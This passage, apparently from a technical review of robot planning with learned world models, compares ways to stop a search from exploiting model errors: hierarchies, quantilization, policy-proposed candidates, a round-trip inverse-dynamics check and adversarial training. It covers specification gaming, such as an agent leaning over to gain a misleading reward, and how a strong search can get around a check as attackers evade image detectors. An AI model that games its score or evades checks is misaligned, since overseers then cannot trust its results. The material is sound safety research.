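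An unreachable subgoal can also make the lower planner easier to mislead, because it leaves the planner with no good options. The researchers found that the upper level sometimes proposed subgoals the lower level couldn't reach. This happened more often when they described each macro-action with more numbers, and four numbers gave the best compromise.

Some features of the design make exploitation harder. The upper level chooses only eight numbers, far fewer than a long plan of ordinary actions would need. Its model looks two seconds ahead with one prediction, while the ordinary model has to run up to 16 times on its own output. The upper model is also more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. The planner clips each number in a macro-action to the middle 96% of the range seen in recent training. This excludes extreme values but still allows unusual combinations of ordinary ones. Tian and colleagues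 traced failures on Cube to such combinations.

A hierarchy is therefore probably safer than one long plan made of ordinary actions. It is probably riskier than a short plan whose subgoals a careful person chose, because a search chooses the subgoals instead.

The published results don't show how large this risk is. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and Zhang and colleagues both plot success against computation, but their main curves show the best result achieved within each compute budget. Such curves can't fall, so they would hide any setting in which a stronger upper-level search made the agent worse. No one seems to have published a clearer test, which would hold the lower level fixed, strengthen only the upper-level search, and compare the futures it predicts with the states the agent reaches.

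H-JEPA's upper levels can also drop details that matter to the task. The lower levels choose actions by how closely the result matches the subgoal in the upper level's features. If those features leave out whether a carried cup is tilting, a plan that spills the cup scores as well as one that keeps it upright. In the tests, the upper levels dropped details in mazes, where fast and slow movements differ greatly, but hardly any in the tasks with blocks and cubes. The problem may therefore be mild for robot arms, although Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical one.

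PILOT avoids much of the upper-level risk because it doesn't search for subgoals. The generator makes one video per episode, and nothing selects it for a high score, so any mistakes in it are ordinary prediction errors rather than errors found by a search. The lower planner still searches for actions that lead towards each frame, and Liu and colleagues list misranked actions among the causes of failure.

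### Long plans without subgoals

Other researchers have tried to make long plans work directly. GRASP, a planner from Psenka and colleagues, adjusts the intermediate states along with the actions and penalizes states that disagree with the model's predictions. This lets it work on all the steps in parallel, and random changes to the states help it escape dead ends. On long tasks, it succeeded more often than CEM and took less time. But it still optimizes a long imagined future, so it can exploit a model error at any step.

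*Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of predictions instead. Its model takes a variable-length sequence of actions and predicts the state at the end in one jump. With ten-action jumps, for example, a thirty-action plan would need three predictions instead of thirty. Across the paper's tasks, this improved results by an average of 13% over LeWM, a model that predicts one step at a time.

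Du and colleagues argue that their approach avoids a weakness of hierarchical planners, whose subgoals may be impossible to reach. Their model always predicts the result of a specific sequence of actions that the agent could perform. However, any block of actions can still give a search a great deal to adjust within a single prediction.

### When little is lost

For nearby goals, short-horizon planners without subgoals often do almost as well as hierarchical ones. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compared the two at increasing distances between start and goal, measured in time steps within a recording for Push-T and in grid squares along the shortest path for the maze.

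| Task | Distance to the goal | Single-level planner | Hierarchical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 | 44% | 83% |

The single-level planner looked further ahead for more distant goals, so a fixed short horizon alone doesn't explain the widening gap. But the gap does show that planning in stages helps little when the goal is close. An arm that only has to reach a visible position or pull a drawer straight out may need to plan only a few steps ahead.

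Older work also suggests that planning over short horizons gives up little. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) studied agents that use imagined rollouts to improve their learned value estimates. Longer rollouts brought only small gains even when exact dynamics replaced the learned model, so model errors were probably not the main obstacle to benefiting from longer rollouts.

This seems to conflict with the results of Alrasheed and colleagues, where longer rollouts helped a great deal with both the learned model and the simulator. The likely explanation is that the planners score the end of a rollout differently. A learned value function already estimates later rewards, so a few more imagined steps add little information. A planner that uses distance to the goal needs longer rollouts to find a detour, because that distance doesn't account for walls or grasps. Engineers with a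 good value estimate therefore lose little by shortening the horizon, but they then depend on that estimate being accurate wherever the search leads.

A good estimate isn't guaranteed. Singh's learned score worked very well in a two-room maze, but Alrasheed and colleagues found that scores learned from demonstrations were no better than plain feature distance on their robot tasks.

Engineers can partly check in advance whether a short horizon will be enough. Alrasheed and colleagues used the plannable range to predict which of eight further tasks the planner would nearly always solve and which it would mostly fail, and were right about seven. The check needs expert demonstrations of each task, so it is least available for new tasks that no one has yet demonstrated.

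## Limiting or checking the search

A short horizon reduces the number of predictions in each plan, but it doesn't limit how many plans the search compares or correct the model's errors about them. Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that if a planner minimizes only the predicted distance to the goal, nothing keeps its actions or predicted states close to the training data. Engineers can restrict the candidate plans, weaken the search, add a second test of each plan or remove errors from the model. All of these work at any horizon, even a single step.

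### Choosing at random among good ordinary actions

Quantilization has the clearest guarantee of these measures. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by predicted score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of picking the best. With q = 0.01, a program could draw 10,000 ordinary actions, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and perform one of those at random.

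An action that makes up a share D(a) of ordinary behaviour can make up at most D(a)/q of the quantilizer's choices. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour causes an accident once in 100,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 1,000 actions. This bound holds however badly the world model ranks the actions.

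It also holds no matter how many candidates the program draws. In the earlier example of random sampling, one ordinary candidate in 1,000 was dangerous and outranked every safe one, so a planner that took the best of 10,000 almost always performed a dangerous action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so 10% of the time, whether it drew 10,000 candidates or a million, because dangerous actions make up a tenth of the top 1% of candidates.

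A 10% risk is still terrible, so the guarantee is only useful if ordinary behaviour is already very safe. The recorded behaviour of a careful operator might be safe enough, but that of a robot moving at random probably isn't.

The guarantee also depends on an action's hidden effects not being much better than its score suggests, though they can be much worse (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, ordinary behaviour may look harmless on average only because rare benefits offset rare disasters. Selecting by score could then keep the disasters and lose the benefits, so only exact imitation of that behaviour has a guarantee.

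Replanning weakens the guarantee too. Suppose an accident requires two particular actions in a row, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each one separately. The pair can be up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing whole two-action plans keeps the limit at 100 times, but the agent then can't respond to what it observes after the first action. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

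Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions does not give a planner the same protection as quantilization's random choice, which spreads the risk across actions. The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains that a planner with such a penalty still tends to settle on one particular action, and nothing limits how bad that action can be.

The same objection applies to an early world-model planner that Carey describes as an independent rediscovery of quantilization. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a model of which action sequences are typical and had the planner search only among those. Its plans were smooth, like the world model's training data, whereas a direct search over actions produced sharp jumps unlike anything in that data. The restriction shrank the gap between predicted and real results, and the robot earned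 more reward. But the planner still optimized among typical sequences, so quantilization's 1/q limit doesn't apply to it.

Carey tested agents with deliberately misleading rewards. One task rewarded a simulated one-legged hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to move forward without falling, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizers did substantially better only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

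Critics argue that quantilization gives too little in return for the risk it allows. Each time engineers halve q, they double the permitted harm but only halve the range of choices. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post, concludes that training a larger model for longer would probably improve performance more. This seems right when the main concern is capability, but a larger model doesn't provide a quantilizer's limit on harm, which doesn't depend on the accuracy of its world model.

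### Letting a trained policy propose the candidates

Ordinary actions are a poor starting point for a search when hardly any of them work. *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-level H-JEPA planner on the block-pushing task Push-T. When the upper level drew 32 plans at random from the recorded range of behaviour and chose the best, the agent failed in all 150 trials. Engineers can get better candidates by training a policy to propose them.

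Alrasheed and colleagues did this with a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. At every control step, the policy proposed eight action sequences, the world model predicted their outcomes, and the robot performed the first step of the sequence that came closest to a nearby subgoal. They found that this raised success from 65% to 77% over sixteen tasks, without lowering it on any of them. An untrained world model did worse than the policy alone, so the gain came from the model's predictions.

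Success peaked at sixteen candidates on the seven tasks used to compare different numbers, so a larger search had no benefit there. A small search also limits the risk. If the eight proposals are independent samples from the policy, picking one makes any particular action at most eight times as likely as under the policy alone. A policy that makes a dangerous choice once in 100,000 decisions on its own would then make one at most once in 12,500 with the search.

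A more accurate world model would also have added little. On those seven tasks, the world model gave 82% of the improvement that an exact simulator gave when choosing among the same kind of proposals. The main limit was the policy that made the proposals. On new versions of familiar tasks, choosing among them raised success from 25% to 49%, but on tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because none of the proposals were good. The subgoals came from expert demonstrations, so these figures don't show how well the system would do without them.

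Li and colleagues trained networks to propose plans for existing H-JEPA models. On Push-T, success rose with the number of top-level proposals:

| Top-level plans | Success | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 proposal | 18.7% | 279 |
| 4 proposals | 38.7% | 165 |
| 8 proposals | 42.0% | 130 |
| 32 proposals | 48.0% | 74 |
| Original gradient search | 42.0% | 17 |

The gradient search found plans with a far lower predicted cost than any of the proposals, but made no clear difference to the success rate. Adding five gradient steps to the best of 32 proposals cut its predicted cost to 23. The success rate was 52% with the gradient steps and 48% without them in the first 150 trials, then 49.5% with them and 53.5% without them in another 200. The expert's actions had a predicted cost of 215, so a very low predicted cost was not necessary for success.

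Across four tasks and three depths of hierarchy, the proposal networks never did significantly worse than gradient search, and their best gain was 33 percentage points. They also made planning much faster. But Li and colleagues trained the networks partly to minimize the world model's predicted cost, so the networks may have learned to exploit some of the model's errors. To discourage this, Li and colleagues also trained them to imitate recorded actions. Choosing among a few proposals limits the search at decision time, but it can't remove any exploitation the networks learned in training.

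### Repairing one planner in several ways

Tian and colleagues compared several measures on Wall, the task whose training data misstate how far the agent moves. The table shows how often CEM's final plan succeeded without replanning:

| Measure | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Action clipping | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty when models disagree | 61% | not reported | not reported |
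| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Corrected training labels | 82–85% | not reported | not reported |

Clipping, the limit on action range described earlier, is very easy to add. But it doesn't prevent harmful combinations of ordinary actions, and it can rule out actions that some tasks need.

Early stopping ends the search before its plans get worse. Tian and colleagues chose the number of rounds on separate practice problems, and on Wall, stopping there did as well as stopping at the round that turned out to be best. Early stopping also saves computation. But engineers have to execute plans on practice problems to find the right number, and stopping too soon fails to make full use of the model's good predictions. On PushT with DINO-WM, Jia and colleagues found that most failures came from too little search.

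For the disagreement penalty, Tian and colleagues trained four more versions of the world model and marked down plans on which the five versions disagreed. The penalty can only catch errors that the versions don't share. If the new versions were trained on the same mislabelled positions, they probably made much the same mistake about distance, which may explain why the penalty helped less than the round-trip check.

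The size of the penalty also matters. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that penalizing disagreement gave small gains on Reacher, PushT and Cube at well-chosen settings, but stronger penalties lowered success on PushT and TwoRoom. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that combining several saved versions of a model worked better than spending the same computation on one version. But running five versions takes five times the computation of running one, and combining them doesn't correct a misleading planning score.

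Correcting the labels removes the error itself. The corrected model described earlier, which had 82% success, used true positions from the simulator. Tian and colleagues also tried reading the positions from the recorded images, which gave 85%. The second method is more practical for real robots because it doesn't require an exact simulator. Both methods, though, required someone to discover first that the stored positions were wrong.

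### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The round-trip check tests whether the planned actions fit the movement that the world model predicts for them. It uses a small inverse-dynamics network, which takes two consecutive states and estimates the action that led from one to the other. The check works as follows:

1. Before planning, engineers train the network on recorded images. From each pair of images it learns to estimate the sum of the five actions between them.
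2. During planning, the world model predicts the states that each candidate plan would produce.
3. The network estimates the summed action between each pair of consecutive predicted states.
4. The planner compares these estimates with the planned actions and penalizes any mismatch.

The planner then minimizes

ĉ(a) + λr(a),

where ĉ is the predicted distance to the goal, r is the average squared mismatch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On Wall, for example, a plan might contain four units of movement to the right while the model predicts a shift that normally follows two units. The network would estimate two, and the plan would lose some of its advantage.

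The network estimates the sum of the actions between two states because the states don't determine the individual actions. A version that estimated every action raised success on Wall only to 64%. With replanning, it lowered success from 88% to 76%, presumably because it penalized many good plans for details that can't be inferred from the two states.

Of the problems CEM solved on Wall, it later lost 52% without the check and 10% with it. The check also raised the success rate of the MPPI planner with JEPA-WM from 56% to 94%. Tian and colleagues trained the network for Wall in under five minutes, and the check increased planning time by only 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a similar check for models that generate actions and an imagined future together. That check also compares the planned gripper commands with those implied by the imagined future.

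Replanning reduced the check's benefit on some tasks. With replanning, the check raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall. It still helped the agent succeed sooner on Wall, where 66% of first plans worked with the check and 54% without it.

The penalty brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost a solution they had found. Success fell from 67% to 52% on block pushing with JEPA-WM and from 100% to 92% on the maze with DINO-WM. A penalty can change a correct ranking as well as a wrong one, so Tian and colleagues recommend not using it on such planners. To decide which planners need it, engineers can execute the plan from every search round on about 50 practice problems. That is easy in a simulator, but not on a robot that might break something.

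The check also improved the result on Reacher only from 37% to 41%. In that task, each action sets the turning force at a joint, so the effect of several actions isn't just their sum.

A more serious gap is that the predicted movement can match the plan while the predicted result is wrong. In the ball-and-cup task, the model might correctly predict how the cup moves but wrongly predict that the ball passes through the bottom of the cup. The network could still recover the right action from the cup's movement, so the plan might well pass. A model might also wrongly predict that a payment button opens a review page, and that page would still fit the planned click. The check therefore offers little protection against irreversible mistakes of this kind.

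### Training the model on altered examples

Adversarial training tries to remove errors that a search might exploit before any planning begins. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method described earlier, which trains the model on recordings altered to increase its prediction error, and compared success rates with replanning:

| Task | Gradient search, original model | Gradient search after adversarial training | CEM |
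|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

These are large gains, and the gap between predicted and real results also shrank. But the original gradient planner was unusually prone to exploiting the model, so the gains may be smaller for a planner like CEM. Agrawal and colleagues also found that altering the examples too much can reduce performance, and they have not yet tested the method on a physical robot. The training sets no upper limit on the remaining errors, because it includes only one approximate worst case near each recorded example.

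A more obvious remedy was to run the gradient planner's plans in the simulator, add the real outcomes to the training data and retrain the model. This raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% but didn't improve it on PushT or Wall, and the gap between predicted and real results didn't shrink.

This seems to conflict with Ross and Bagnell's theory, in which retraining on the agent's own behaviour removes the penalty for visiting unfamiliar states. But their bound also includes the planner's shortfall, ε_opt, which is large if a gradient search gets stuck on poor plans. Retraining on more data doesn't necessarily fix that. Agrawal and colleagues found that it hardly changed how smoothly the score varied with the actions, whereas adversarial training made the score vary more smoothly.

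### Whether a stronger search will exploit the check

Adding a check gives the planner a new score to optimize. If some harmful plan has both a low predicted cost and a small mismatch, a strong enough search can find it. The single-step argument then applies to the combined score as it did to the original.

Research on adversarial images supports this objection. Tian and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who in 2017 bypassed ten methods for detecting such images, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who in 2018 circumvented a range of other defences. Detectors that work on ordinary attacks can fail against an attacker who designs an attack to evade them. A planner that includes the check in its score is in much the same position as such an attacker, because in every round it keeps the candidates that do best on the model's prediction and the check combined.

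The reply is that a check for planners has an easier job than an image detector. A detector has to decide whether a single image is genuine, whereas the check only has to reorder candidates for the same problem. If the world model prefers a bad plan to a good one, the penalty corrects the order when

λ(r_bad − r_good) > ĉ_good − ĉ_bad.

Suppose the model predicts that the bad plan ends 0.2 closer to the goal than the good plan, and λ is 0.5. The check then succeeds if the bad plan's mismatch is more than 0.4 larger than the good plan's. It doesn't have to identify either plan as good or bad, and it can succeed on this pair even if it fails on others.

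This explains how an imperfect check can help so much, but it doesn't answer the objection for much stronger searches. The inequality has to hold for whichever bad plan the search finds, and a longer search may find one with a smaller mismatch. On Wall, doubling the number of rounds from 30 to 60 cut success from 76% to 65% with the check and from 39% to 28% without it, so the check remained very useful but didn't stop the decline. Tripling the number of candidates per round caused no such drop, and on Cube and TwoRoom, doubling the rounds barely changed success with the check.

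Engineers could instead keep the check out of the search and apply it once to the final plan. The optimizer could not then adapt to the check, but the check would have to judge a single plan, which is the harder task that image detectors face. If the agent searched again after every rejection until a plan passed, it would also gradually select for plans that the check misses.

A better option may be to have a trained policy propose a small set of plans, such as eight, and apply the check only to those. The check could then improve the choice of plan without a long search that might find its weaknesses. Even if both the world model and the check failed to catch a harmful plan, the agent choosing among eight proposals would be at most eight times as likely to pick it as the policy alone.
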